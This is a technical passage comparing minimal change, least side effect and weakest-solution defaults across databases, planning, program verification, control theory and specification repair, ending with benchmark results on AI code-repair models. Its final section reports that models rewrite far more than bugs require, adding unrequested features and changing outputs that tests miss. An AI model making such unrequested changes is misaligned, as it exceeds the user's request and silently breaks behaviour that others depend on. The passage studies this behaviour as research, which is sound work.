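Makhija and Gatterbauer (2024), in *Is Integer Linear Programming All You Need for Deletion Propagation?*, treat both problems as versions of one. Let D be the stored rows, Q(D) the view, t the unwanted view row and Γ the set of stored rows that the solver deletes. Both problems require that t no longer appears in Q(D \ Γ). They differ in what the solver minimises:

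- Source side effects: |Γ|
- View side effects: |Q(D)| − |Q(D \ Γ)|

The view count includes t, but this adds one to every solution and so doesn't affect the choice. A stored table is also a view that shows all its own rows. Minimising |Γ| therefore means changing the stored tables as little as possible, and the two problems differ only in which view the solver tries to change least.

This leads to a more general problem in which the user can specify views that must lose rows, views that must keep rows, and views that should lose as few or as many rows as possible. In one example, an airline wants to cut its operating costs by at least 2% while losing as few direct and one-stop connections as possible, and none of its most popular ones. Makhija and Gatterbauer solve all these problems with one standard optimisation method. They show that it runs in polynomial time in every case they examined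 that was already known to be solvable in polynomial time.

The choice of view would also matter in John's office. If he is the only active member of g1 and g2, the solver could remove f1 from those groups instead of removing John. Both repairs take two deletions and remove no other rows from the view of files. But if the office also uses the groups as mailing lists, removing f1 avoids the side effect of dropping John from two lists.

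A solver can even make large changes to the tables without affecting a particular view. Makhija and Gatterbauer's framework includes the smallest witness problem, in which the solver deletes as many stored rows as it can while keeping the whole view intact. In John's original view, the solver could delete his membership of g2 and g2's access to f1, because he can still reach f1 through g1. How much least side effect limits changes therefore depends on which effects are counted, and Makhija and Gatterbauer leave that choice to the user.

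### Plans that clean up after themselves

In planning, a solver that starts with an empty plan edits it by adding actions, so minimal change favours the shortest plan. Klassen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of side effect that a plan can have:

- A fluent side effect is simply a changed fact outside the goal. ("Fluent" is the planning term for a fact that can change over time.)
- A goal side effect makes it impossible for an agent to reach a goal that it could have reached before.
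- A policy side effect stops an agent's existing way of reaching a goal from working, even if another way remains.

In their main example, a robot truck has to reach a factory, but it leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals cannot enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it blocks all three goals. It can clean up to three squares on the way, and a plan that cleans the right ones blocks only one goal, but the cleaning adds actions that aren't needed to reach the factory. Even then, the raccoon has to take a new path to the fountain, so this plan has one goal side effect and two policy side effects.

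To find plans with few side effects, Klassen and colleagues turn the task into one where side effects cost money, in effect, and the planner looks for the cheapest plan. For fluent side effects, this works as follows:

1. The planner takes ordinary actions, all of them free, until it reaches the goal.
2. It takes a special action that ends the ordinary part of the plan.
3. For each fact outside the goal, it takes one bookkeeping action. This is free if the fact has its original value and costs 1 if the fact has changed.

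The total cost is the number of fluent side effects. The other two kinds work similarly, but the planner also needs a list of goals that agents might want to pursue, with a weight for each. A goal's weight is added to the cost whenever the plan blocks that goal or spoils the agent's way of reaching it. Klassen and colleagues were inspired by penalties that encourage an agent to preserve its own ability to pursue other goals. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* proves that the lowest cost in the converted task always equals the lowest possible side-effect score in the original.

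The method doesn't penalize ordinary actions, so a plan with 500 actions ranks equally with a plan with five if both have the same side effects. It therefore ignores minimal change, even as a tie-break. A planner could add that tie-break by giving each ordinary action a tiny penalty, as long as the total for a whole plan stayed below the penalty for one side effect.

### What the experiments measured

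Klassen and colleagues tested these methods on 12 planning problems, two of which were copies of another with irrelevant objects added. The results for four of the problems show how changing fewer facts affected the goals of other agents:

| Problem | Facts changed: ordinary plan | Facts changed: fewest possible | Goals blocked: ordinary plan | Goals blocked: plan with fewest changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
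| Truck and animals | 17 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Floor painting, first version | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Floor painting, third version | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Crate storage, third version | 14 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

Changing fewer facts sometimes helped the other agents and sometimes didn't. In the truck problem, it left all three animal goals blocked. In the first floor-painting problem, it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. When the planner minimised blocked goals directly, it blocked one in the truck problem and none in the other 11. Minimising blocked goals is therefore a better way to avoid harming other agents than minimising changed facts, but it requires information about which goals those agents might have. Klassen and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on the problems they chose.

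The researchers reported side effects and computing times but not plan lengths, so we can't tell from the experiments how many extra actions the cleaner plans needed. The ordinary planner took half a second or less on each problem, while finding the plan with the fewest changed facts took 6 to 164 seconds, excluding the time to convert the task.

### When to stop counting

A solver also has to decide when to count side effects. Klassen and McIlraith's *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, an earlier version of the work, gives the example of somebody who leaves the house door open while out buying groceries. If they close and lock it when they return, the final state shows no sign that the house was open to anyone for most of the trip. The paper therefore suggests also measuring the differences from the initial state after every action and adding them up.

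Suppose the door starts closed and locked, and the solver counts only those two facts. The shortest plan is to unlock the door, open it, go out, travel to the shop, buy the groceries, travel back and go in. Closing the door, locking it, unlocking it again or reopening it adds one action each time.

| Plan | Actions | Side effects at the end | Side effects summed over every step |
|---|---|---|---|
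| Leave the door open for good | 7 | 2 | 13 |
| Lock up on returning | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| Lock up on leaving and on returning | 13 | 0 | 12 |

Each way of counting favours a different plan. Minimal change favours leaving the door open permanently. Counting side effects at the end produces a tie between the other two plans, and locking up only on returning then wins because it takes fewer actions. The summed count favours the longest plan, which keeps the house locked while its owner is out.

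However, the summed count also ranks leaving the door open for good above locking it on returning. The count stops when the plan ends, so an open door adds nothing after the last action, while closing it adds a step at which the door is still unlocked. Klassen and McIlraith suggest that a solver could use the summed count either alone or to break ties between plans with equally few side effects at the end. Using it only as a tie-break avoids this problem, because a plan that leaves the door open ends with more side effects than one that locks it.

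### Before acting or without acting

Another possible baseline is what would have happened if the solver had done nothing. In John's database, this is the same as the state before the solver acted, because nobody else edits the tables in the meantime.

Suppose instead that somebody has left a tap running over a full basin, and the task is "the tap must be off". The floor is still dry. If the solver does nothing, water will soon cover the floor, and at six o'clock a timer will turn the heating on. At seven o'clock, the solver's possible plans compare as follows:

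| Plan | Actions | Side effects compared with the state before acting | Side effects compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the tap | 1 | 1 (the heating is on) | 1 (the floor is dry) |
| Turn off the tap and, after six, the heating | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Turn off the tap and pour water on the floor | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Minimal change favours turning off the tap and leaving everything else alone. Least side effect favours a second action with either baseline. If the baseline is the state before acting, the solver also turns off heating that somebody else wanted on. If the baseline is what would have happened anyway, the solver floods the floor, because a dry floor counts as an effect that nobody requested. Both actions reduce the number of side effects, as does locking the door after a shopping trip, so the number alone cannot distinguish sensible cleaning up from pointless interference.

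Anyone who knows why people turn off taps would probably say the dry floor shouldn't count as a side effect, because it follows from turning off the tap. But the requirement mentions only the tap. Klassen and McIlraith distinguish necessary side effects, which occur in every plan that reaches the goal, from discretionary ones, which a different plan could avoid. Under the do-nothing baseline, the dry floor would be discretionary, because the solver could keep the floor wet by pouring water.

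### Side effects that no plan avoids

A necessary side effect adds the same amount to the count for every plan, so it can't change which plan the solver chooses. It can still matter a great deal to the user, who might withdraw the request on learning of it. Hopkins's master's thesis, *Use of Minimal Abstraction to Address Goal Underspecification* (2026), proposes a way to inform the user. The method calculates which side effects of a stated goal may be unavoidable and finds the simplest level of description at which the user can reason about them. The user can then decide which ones are acceptable.

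A solver may also be unable to avoid every loss, even if it could avoid any one of them. To save all three animal goals, Klassen and McIlraith's truck would have to clean four squares, but it can clean only three. One plan lets the beaver reach either the tree or the wood but cuts the raccoon off from the fountain. Another keeps the tree and the fountain reachable but blocks the wood. Each plan blocks one goal, so a solver that weights all goals equally has no reason to prefer either. Counting policy side effects as well would favour the plan that cuts off the raccoon, because the other plan also forces the raccoon to take a different path to the fountain.

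## When does the weakest solution part from the other two, and when do all three agree?

Minimal change and least side effect both measure how far a solution departs from a starting point. Weakness measures how much a solution leaves open, regardless of the starting point, so the weakest solution was C, which left F4 open to the whole office.

The weakest solution is nevertheless the standard default in several fields. In some, there is no earlier arrangement to disturb, and in others, the solver cannot lift an existing restriction.

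### Asking as little as possible of the caller

Edsger Dijkstra introduced the weakest precondition in 1975 for reasoning about programs. Let S be a program and R a condition that should hold when S finishes. The weakest precondition, wp(S, R), holds in exactly those starting states from which S is certain to finish with R true. Any other starting condition that guarantees this outcome implies wp(S, R), so there is only one weakest precondition.

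Programmers calculate the weakest precondition by working backwards. For a statement that sets x to the value of an expression E, wp(x := E, R) is R with E in place of x. For two statements in a row, wp(S₁; S₂, R) = wp(S₁, wp(S₂, R)).

Suppose a cash machine pays out $30 and then charges a $2 fee, so the program runs `balance := balance - 30` followed by `balance := balance - 2`. The balance must not end up below zero.

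1. Before the fee, the program needs balance − 2 ≥ 0, which means balance ≥ 2.
2. Before the payout, it needs balance − 30 ≥ 2, which means balance ≥ 32.

The weakest precondition is therefore balance ≥ 32. A precondition of balance ≥ 100 would also be safe, but it would turn away customers the machine could serve. A precondition is a demand on whoever runs the program, so it makes sense to demand as little as possible. Working out a precondition also has no side effects to weigh against choosing the weakest one.

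### Restrictions that nobody asked to lift

Now suppose the machine already pays out only if the check `balance >= 30 and hour < 22` passes. Whoever wrote the check forgot the fee. The task is "a withdrawal must never leave the balance below zero", and the solver may edit only the check.

| New check | Edits | Withdrawals affected |
|---|---|---|
| `balance >= 32 and hour < 22` | 1 | The machine refuses balances of $30 and $31, as the task requires |
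| `balance >= 32` | 2 | The machine also starts paying out after 22:00 |

Least side effect favours the check that keeps the time limit. Minimal change also allows that check, but ranks it equal with other single edits, such as raising the 30 to 50. Weakness favours the check without the time limit, because the time of day doesn't affect whether a balance falls below zero.

The bank may have set the limit to deter robberies, or the limit may be left over from a maintenance schedule that ended years ago. The solver can't tell which, and if it puts weakness first, it would remove the limit either way. It would then write the same check as someone who started from scratch and knew only the requirement.

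### Controllers that can only disable

Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham developed supervisory control theory in the 1980s for systems such as production lines. A supervisor monitors the events in a system and can disable some of them, such as starting a machine, but not others, such as a breakdown. A maximally permissive supervisor prevents every forbidden sequence of events while disabling as little as possible.

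Suppose a machine drops finished parts into a tray that holds one part, and the supervisor can stop the machine from starting but not from finishing. To prevent an overflow, the supervisor has to keep the machine from starting while the tray is full. This also rules out some harmless sequences, in which a worker would have emptied the tray before the machine finished the next part. Every safe supervisor has to rule these out, even the most permissive one.

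Ramadge and Wonham showed that a single maximally permissive supervisor exists under their basic assumptions. If a supervisor could safely enforce either of two sets of behaviour, it could also safely enforce the two combined. Combining all such sets therefore gives the largest set that a supervisor could safely enforce.

This is as much a success for least side effect as for weakness. A supervisor can only remove behaviour from the uncontrolled system, so the one that permits the most also removes the least. The cash machine is different because the solver can add behaviour by deleting the time limit.

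Dave, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Repair For Omega-regular Properties*, treat finding the change that uses the fewest resources and finding the smallest restriction as separate problems. In their example, an eavesdropper can tell from a 3D printer's motor whether it is printing squares or triangles. The designer can add fake motor movements, each using three units of power, so that both shapes seem to recur forever. If the printer makes only triangles, adding a fake square after every triangle uses an average of three units per triangle, while adding one after every third triangle uses an average of one. Both satisfy the requirement, so the designer looks for an option that uses little power.

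In the other problem, an attacker controls the changes, up to some limit on cost. Like the supervisor, the designer can only remove behaviour, here the printer's. Dave and colleagues ask for the smallest restriction that leaves the attacker nothing to exploit.

### Weakest assumptions

Reactive synthesis builds a controller automatically from a formal specification. The controller has to meet the specification whatever its environment does, and often no controller can. Engineers may then add an assumption about the environment, so that the controller has to meet the specification only when the assumption holds. They generally prefer weaker assumptions, because the controller's guarantees then cover more environments.

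*Maximal Specification Synthesis* (Albarghouthi, Dillig and Gurfinkel, 2016) applies a similar approach to programs that call procedures whose code is unavailable. It looks for the most permissive specifications of those procedures that still make the calling program correct.

One assumption is usually considered weaker than another if the other implies it. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2018), in *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae*, point out that this test cannot rank many pairs. Suppose three devices share a communication channel. "Device 1 keeps requesting access" seems less demanding than "devices 2 and 3 both keep requesting access", but neither implies the other.

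Their measure ranks such pairs by how quickly the number of permitted sequences grows with length. With three true-or-false variables a, b and c, there are eight possible states at each step. The formula "a and b are always true" permits two of them, while "c is always true" permits four. For simple formulas like these, the measure is log(permitted states) / log(all states). It is 1/3 for the first formula and 2/3 for the second, so the second is weaker.

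Cavezza and colleagues tested the measure on candidate assumptions for two versions of a communication protocol. In one version, implication ranked 63.9% of 36 pairs and the measure ranked 88.9%. In the other, implication ranked 69.1% of 136 pairs and the measure ranked 79.4%. Implication's share is probably high for this kind of problem, because the search built each candidate by adding conditions to an earlier one, and a longer list always implies the shorter list it grew from.

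The measure can also give two formulas the same score when implication ranks one as weaker. "The lift is always stopped" implies "once the lift stops, it stays stopped", but not the reverse. Over n steps, one sequence satisfies the first formula and n + 1 satisfy the second. Neither number grows exponentially, so both formulas score zero.

In another lift example, two candidate assumptions have the same form: "nobody ever presses the button for floor 1" and "the alarm never sounds". The measure ranks the alarm assumption as weaker because it excludes only behaviour in which the lift ends up stopped, while the button assumption excludes every trip to floor 1. This ranking is reasonable as a count, but a controller designed on the alarm assumption need not meet any of its requirements once the alarm sounds, and most people would want to know that before accepting the assumption.

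### Does the weakest answer generalise best?

These fields prefer weakness for practical reasons. *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) makes the more ambitious argument that the weakest solution is the most likely to be right about whatever the solver has not been told. The solver knows part of a task, such as a few worked examples, and needs a hypothesis that fits the whole task. Bennett argues against the view that the shortest hypothesis generalises best. If the starting text is empty, the smallest edit also produces the shortest text, so his argument would favour weakness over minimal change too.

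Bennett measures length by the number of basic facts a hypothesis asserts, and weakness by the number of fuller statements that contain it. In one example, two hypotheses fit everything known. One asserts a single fact and appears in two fuller statements, while the other asserts two facts and appears in four, so the shorter hypothesis is not the weaker one. Similarly, the sentence "all things are blue crabs" rules out almost everything even though it is short.

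His proof counts possible continuations of the task. Suppose N decisions lie outside the known part, and a hypothesis permits w of them. Any set of those N decisions might turn out to be the correct ones, which gives 2^N possibilities, and the hypothesis permits all the correct decisions in 2^w of them. If every possibility is equally likely, its chance of generalising is

2^w / 2^N

so each further decision it permits doubles the chance.

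In the office example, the requirement leaves 18 user-file pairs undecided. Suppose the author has in mind a list of pairs that people need open, and all 2^18 possible lists are equally likely. Solution B opens 13 of the pairs, so it covers 2^13 of the lists, or one in 32. Solution C opens all 18 and covers every list.

However, this count does not penalise a solution for opening pairs that are missing from the list. Suppose instead that the author has a complete table in mind, with every pair marked open or closed. There are still 2^18 equally likely tables, but B and C now each match exactly one, so they are equally likely to be right.

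Bennett's own definition of a successful hypothesis resembles the complete table, because the decisions that the hypothesis permits in the task's situations must be exactly the correct ones. For any set of situations, each hypothesis therefore fits exactly one set of correct decisions. If every combination of situations and correct decisions is equally likely, all hypotheses that fit the known part are equally likely to fit the rest. The proof's advantage for weak hypotheses depends on counting only the correct decisions they cover and ignoring any incorrect ones they permit.

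Bennett explicitly assumes that all tasks are equally likely and accepts that another rule could do better on selected tasks. He also states that the proof depends on his formal model of cognition.

This objection applies less to his experiment, because a hypothesis succeeded only if its predictions matched the correct answers exactly. A program received some of the 16 possible sums or products for four-bit inputs. It then found the weakest and the shortest hypotheses that fitted them, and used each to predict all 16.

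| Operation | Examples seen | Weakest hypothesis succeeded | Shortest hypothesis succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

Bennett reports that the weakest hypothesis generalised 1.1 to 5 times as often as the shortest. Both ends of that range come from the trials with six examples, where neither method succeeded often. With 10 or 14 examples, the weakest hypothesis generalised two to three times as often, and those differences are too large to attribute to chance.

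This is good evidence that brevity is a poor guide in this setting, but it covers only two arithmetic operations in one formal language, and the program had no existing arrangement to preserve. It therefore doesn't help decide between B and C.

### When the counts coincide

The three defaults sometimes agree, and we can work out when using the definitions from the access-rule example. P(b) is what the starting point allows, P(x) is what solution x allows, and Q is the set of requested differences.

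Minimal change and least side effect agree if every edit changes exactly one permission and no edit undoes another. The number of edits then equals the number of permissions that differ from the starting point. If every solution also has to make all the changes in Q, then

edits(x) = |Q| + effects(x)

and since |Q| is the same for every solution, fewest edits means fewest unrequested effects. A table with one entry for each user-file pair meets these conditions. The constant shared by ten callers does not, because one edit changes ten time limits. Nor does the shopper's house, where locking the door is an extra action that removes a side effect.

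Least side effect and weakness agree if the solver may only remove permissions and the requirement only forbids particular pairs. Call the forbidden pairs N. A solution can then allow nothing outside P(b) \ N, and each pair it needlessly closes adds one unrequested effect and subtracts one permission:

permits(x) = |P(b) \ N| − effects(x)

In the office, P(b) \ N contains 13 pairs. Solutions C and D both open F4, so the ban on new permissions excludes them. Solution B keeps all 13 pairs, which makes it both the weakest remaining solution and the one with no unrequested effects. But A is still the smaller edit, so all three defaults choose B only if the office also replaces its single rule with one entry per pair.

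John's database is similar. The solver can only delete rows, so the deletion that removes the fewest other rows from the view also leaves the most rows in it. Least side effect and weakest solution therefore agree, but deleting John's "active" row is still the smallest change.

When the solver may only add permissions and the requirement only demands particular ones, weakness and least side effect favor opposite choices, because every unrequested permission raises both the weakness count and the side-effect count. If the task is "guests must be able to read F4", least side effect opens two pairs. Weakness also opens F4 to the three staff members, so that everyone can read everything.

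The agreement in the office example also depends on a ban on new permissions, which "guests must not read F1" does not include. A supervisor on a production line is always under such a ban because it can only disable events. A solver editing access rules would need some other reason to adopt one. The obvious reason is that people who ask for a restriction rarely want new permissions as well, but using it requires knowledge about the people who write the tasks.

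### "Not both"

Even a solver that can only remove permissions may find more than one weakest solution. Suppose an employee can both request and approve payments, and the task is to ensure that they can't do both. The solver can remove either permission. Each solution takes one edit, removes one permission and leaves the other, so the defaults agree but don't determine which permission to remove. With ten employees in the same position, there are 2^10, or 1,024, equally good solutions.

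Unlike with "guests must not read F1", combining two acceptable solutions can now produce an unacceptable one. A table that allows only p is acceptable, and so is one that allows only q, but combining them gives a table that allows both, which is unacceptable. When a requirement forbids particular pairs, combining acceptable tables always gives another acceptable table, so there is always one largest acceptable table. Ramadge and Wonham's single best supervisor depends on the same property, which can fail if a supervisor cannot observe every event. There may then be several maximally permissive supervisors.

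Which solution is weakest can also depend on how the solver compares them. Suppose permission p conflicts with three others, q₁, q₂ and q₃, which are compatible with each other. The solver can remove p and keep the other three, or remove those three and keep only p. Neither result contains the other, so both are weakest if the solver compares them by implication. A solver that counts permissions will remove p, even if the employee uses p every day.

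Abduction, the search for a premise that would explain a given conclusion, can have several weakest answers. *Abductive Reasoning in Intuitionistic Propositional Logic via Theorem Synthesis* (2022) defines a weakest premise as a candidate that implies no other candidate. If the conclusion is "not both p and q" and the only candidates are "not p" and "not q", both qualify.

Whether there is a single weakest solution depends partly on which rules the solver can write. A richer language can remove the tie by allowing "not both p and q" as a candidate, which is weaker than either alternative. In the payments office, this rule would let the employee request or approve any given payment, but not both.

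### A pump, a flood and an explosion

Engineers face a practical version of "not both" when two goals conflict. *ACoRe* (Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023) describes a mine with a pump that removes water. One goal is to switch the pump off when there is methane, which the pump could ignite. The other is to switch it on when the water is high, because the mine could flood. If there is methane and the water is high, no controller can satisfy both.

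Letier and colleagues had proposed two repairs by hand. One adds "and there is no methane" to the goal about high water, so that the pump stays off when both dangers occur. The other adds "and the water is not high" to the goal about methane, so that the pump runs when both occur. The two repairs are almost the same size, but they have opposite effects in the only case that needed repair.

The table shows how the defaults treat them, using counts over the eight combinations of water level, methane and the pump's next setting. It omits a further condition on how quickly the pump lowers the water. The last column divides the number of combinations that both specifications allow by the number that at least one allows. Carvalho and colleagues measure similarity in behaviour the same way, except that their tool estimates the counts over longer sequences.

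| Specification | Combinations allowed | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original goals | 4 | 1 |
| Pump stays off when both dangers occur | 5 | 0.80 |
| Pump runs when both dangers occur | 5 | 0.80 |
| Either setting allowed when both dangers occur | 6 | 0.67 |
| Delete both goals | 8 | 0.50 |

Letier's two repairs are equally similar to the original in behaviour, and the edits differ little in size. The weakest solution is to delete both goals, because the task is only to remove the conflict and a specification with no goals has no conflicts. The pump may then run in methane even when the mine is dry. Carvalho and colleagues avoid such answers by requiring a repair to stay similar to the original, because they assume a competent engineer wrote something close to what was intended.

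### How often the criteria part

ACoRe, a tool by Carvalho and colleagues, searches for repairs that remove the conflicts and scores their similarity to the original in text and in behaviour. It keeps the two scores separate, so it can report several non-dominated repairs. They ran it ten times on each of 25 specifications, using several search methods and examining up to 1,000 candidates per run. One of the two most successful methods found an average of more than one non-dominated repair for 24 of the specifications, and its average across all 25 was about 4.5. The other found an average of more than one for every specification.

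A repair that was closest to the original in both text and behaviour would have dominated every repair with lower scores, so the results suggest that the two kinds of similarity often favour different repairs. They don't give an exact rate of disagreement, because repairs with identical scores also count as non-dominated and a longer search might have found a repair that beat the others on both.

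An earlier tool, AuRUS, provides some evidence on the other side. Brizzio, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting*, designed it to repair specifications that no controller can satisfy. They had reason to expect the two kinds of similarity to conflict, since negating a formula is a single edit that can reverse all the behaviour it describes. AuRUS gives each repair a weighted total of its two similarity scores and a score for whether a controller can satisfy it.

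Brizzio and colleagues tested the tool on 26 specifications, then removed parts of its total score to see what each contributed. They compared the ten highest-ranked repairs from each version. The version that used all three scores almost always found repairs closer to the original in both text and behaviour than the other versions did. In two specifications for a humanoid robot, however, ignoring similarity in text produced repairs that were closer in behaviour.

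Looking for similar text usually helped the tool find similar behaviour. This is compatible with the results from ACoRe. Favouring text close to the original helps a search that starts from random edits find good repairs. Once the search has found them, the two scores can still rank them differently.

One of their examples shows how different the candidates can be. Two processes share a resource, and a controller must eventually grant every request but grant nothing while the resource is unavailable, which is impossible if the resource stays unavailable forever. One repair adds the assumption that the resource keeps becoming available. Another drops the ban on granting an unavailable resource and instead bans granting it to both processes at once, though nobody asked for either change. In an average run, AuRUS found 467 repairs for this specification, and Brizzio and colleagues expect an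 expert to decide which are acceptable.

Neither tool scores repairs by weakness. Both give a repair a higher score for preserving the original behaviour and a lower one for allowing more, so their results concern minimal change and a version of least side effect. The results don't show how often the weakest solution would have been a different repair, although deleting the goals would always have been an option under that criterion in conflicts like the one at the mine.

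Carvalho and colleagues also compared ACoRe's repairs with eight that engineers had written by hand. For three of the eight, including the mine pump, ACoRe found a repair equivalent to the engineers' version or more general. It missed the other five, perhaps because the engineers wanted something that neither kind of similarity captures, or because 1,000 candidates were too few.

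## What do current AI systems do when the defaults conflict?

AI models that repair code tend to depart from minimal change and least side effect at the same time. They rewrite more than the bug requires, and the extra code often changes behaviour that nobody asked them to change.

Most of the evidence comes from tests in which the smallest repair also has the fewest side effects. These tests show what models do by default, but they are weaker evidence of how models would resolve a strict conflict like the constant shared by ten callers. Trade-offs are easier to see in the rewards used to train models to make smaller edits, because researchers have to decide how much a larger edit should lower the reward.

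### Planting a bug to know its repair

*When Models Edit Too Much* used 400 short Python functions from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems with solutions and tests. The researchers planted one or two small bugs in each function, for example by replacing `<` with `<=` or shifting an index by one, and kept the function only if it failed its tests. Each function therefore has a known repair, which is to undo the planted bugs. Half of these repairs change a single token (a word, number or symbol), and none changes more than two lines.

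Let C be the faulty function, G the known repair and M the model's repair. The distance d between two versions is the number of tokens that have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. The excess edit distance is then

excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

For example, suppose a function has 100 tokens and one of them is wrong. The known repair has a distance of 1/100, or 0.01. A model that corrects the token and adds 50 others makes 51 edits and produces a version with 150 tokens, so its distance is 51/150, or 0.34, and its excess over the known repair is 0.33.

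Researchers gave 20 models a function with an off-by-one error in a boundary, five times each. Changing a single line was enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, converting data types, masking missing values and resampling a curve. Its version passed the same five tests. Among the models that passed on all five attempts, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the bug did not require a long repair.

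*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also plants known bugs, but measures precision, the share of a model's edited lines that the repair needed. If a program has two one-line bugs and a model fixes both by editing ten lines, its precision is 20%, before applying the benchmark's small tolerance. All the models in the table had instructions to make minimal edits.

| Model | Programs that passed the tests | Precision |
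|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 79.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 76.1% | 39.7% |

The four models pass tests at almost the same rate, but two of them make more than half of their edits to lines that didn't need to change. The benchmark leaves out programs that at least seven of nine models repaired perfectly, which makes all the scores lower than they would be on a random sample. A high pass rate doesn't require needless edits, since on a second set of longer bugs Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 85.1% with a precision of 77.8%, while GPT-5.5 passed 84.3% with a precision of 60.9%.

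### What the extra code does

Extra code can limit side effects, as in the longer repair of the shared constant. If models wrote extra code for that reason, they would be choosing least side effect over minimal change.

They mostly write it for other reasons. *When Models Edit Too Much* collected 10,000 repairs by five models on a larger set of faulty programs, of which 8,195 passed the tests. In 530 of those, the excess was at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 labelled what each of the 530 had added, and a repair could receive several labels:

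- 64.2% added defensive code, such as input checks and fallbacks.
- 63.2% solved the task again in a different way instead of patching the existing solution.
- 34.7% changed the function's outputs, its side effects or whether it modifies the data it receives.
- 23.6% added features, such as labels and grids on a plot.

One repair in the third group was to a program that records processor use and writes each measurement on its own line. The bugs were in a condition, the timing of a loop and an index. GPT-5.5 fixed them, but also made the program write all the measurements as a single list at the end. The tests passed, but another program that reads the file line by line would probably stop working.

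The researchers then had GPT-5.5 label all 8,195 passing repairs, which shows how edit size and changes in behaviour go together:

| Excess edit distance | Passing repairs | Added defensive code | Changed outputs, side effects or input data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 2,644 | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Above 0, up to 0.1 | 1,432 | 13.8% | 17.9% |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.3 | 2,083 | 34.4% | 29.3% |
| Above 0.3, below 0.5 | 1,506 | 49.1% | 32.9% |
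| 0.5 or more | 530 | 67.5% | 36.4% |

In this setting, minimal change and least side effect both favour smaller edits, because larger edits more often change what the function does. The share of repairs that change behaviour (last column) jumps from 1.6% to 17.9% once a repair goes beyond the known one, then hardly grows above an excess of 0.3. Going by these shares, about seven in eight of the repairs that changed behaviour had an excess below 0.5, so a limit that caught only the edits with the largest excess would miss most of them.

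A model assigned these labels by reading the code without running it. When five models labelled a sample of 500 repairs, they agreed well on defensive code but only moderately on changes in behaviour, so the exact percentages in the last column are somewhat uncertain.

The weakest-solution default would not favour much of this code either. A new check that rejects inputs the original function accepted rules out behaviour that the requirement left open. A fallback does the opposite by letting the function continue where it used to fail. Since the study counts both as defensive code, its numbers don't show whether the models' repairs are stronger or weaker overall.

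Some extra edits do damage that tests can detect. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* examined a sample of repairs that failed despite containing some correct edits. In 39.2% of them, the model had fixed every planted bug but introduced a new one.

How much damage goes undetected depends on the tests, and *Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) gives reason to doubt them. It audits two benchmarks in which a model edits existing code on request. In one, EDIT-Bench, the median problem has four tests. Where tests covered the edited code poorly, 59% of the test suites would not have detected changes outside the part the user wanted edited. A passing score on EDIT-Bench is therefore decent evidence that the model made the requested change, but it does little to show that the model changed nothing else.

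### Asking for a smaller change

In the first experiment of *When Models Edit Too Much*, the request ended "Fix and complete my function". The researchers then added the clause "but keep as much of the original code as possible" and changed nothing else.

| Model | Passed: plain request | Passed: with the clause | Mean excess: plain request | Mean excess: with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 93.2% | 0.070 | 0.056 |
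| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 83.5% | 0.299 | 0.157 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 78.2% | 0.327 | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 77.0% | 0.275 | 0.210 |
| Average of 50 model settings | 81.5% | 83.7% | 0.195 | 0.131 |

The clause reduced the mean excess in all 50 settings and raised the pass rate in 40 of them, by 2.3 percentage points on average. Many of the models could evidently have made smaller repairs from the start, so their large edits reflect how they interpreted the task. The researchers describe the models as acting as if somebody had asked for robust code. That is a reasonable guess about what some people who submit broken functions want, and it shows that these models rely more on such guesses than on a fixed default.

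Stricter wording reduced the excess further. Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, had a mean excess of 0.123 and passed 79.0% of the time with the plain request. A limit of three edited lines reduced the excess to 0.024 and left the pass rate at 79.3%. Telling the model to locate the bug before fixing it reduced the excess to 0.050 and gave the best pass rate, 81.3%.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* found a similar effect in reverse. When the researchers removed the instruction to make minimal edits, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points and GPT-5.1 Codex's fell below 20%. Models given up to three more attempts after a failure passed more tests, but their precision stayed the same or fell, even when they could see the tests and the error messages. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached only about 50% precision in this setting.

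Asking a model for small edits can also make its repairs less accurate. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, added "Please make sure to make minimal changes to the buggy code" to repair tasks in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The share of correct repairs rose from 56.7% to 68.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash but fell from 69.5% to 56.0% for GPT-4. Both models are old now, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the gain in Python applies generally.

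### Why whole repositories seem to disagree

In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied 28 AI repair systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and compared each successful patch with the human developer's. Every system changed more lines than the developers did, and the median system changed 122% more. Explicitly asking for minimal edits didn't appear to help, since systems whose prompts did so changed 209% more lines than the developers, compared with 191% more for systems whose prompts didn't.

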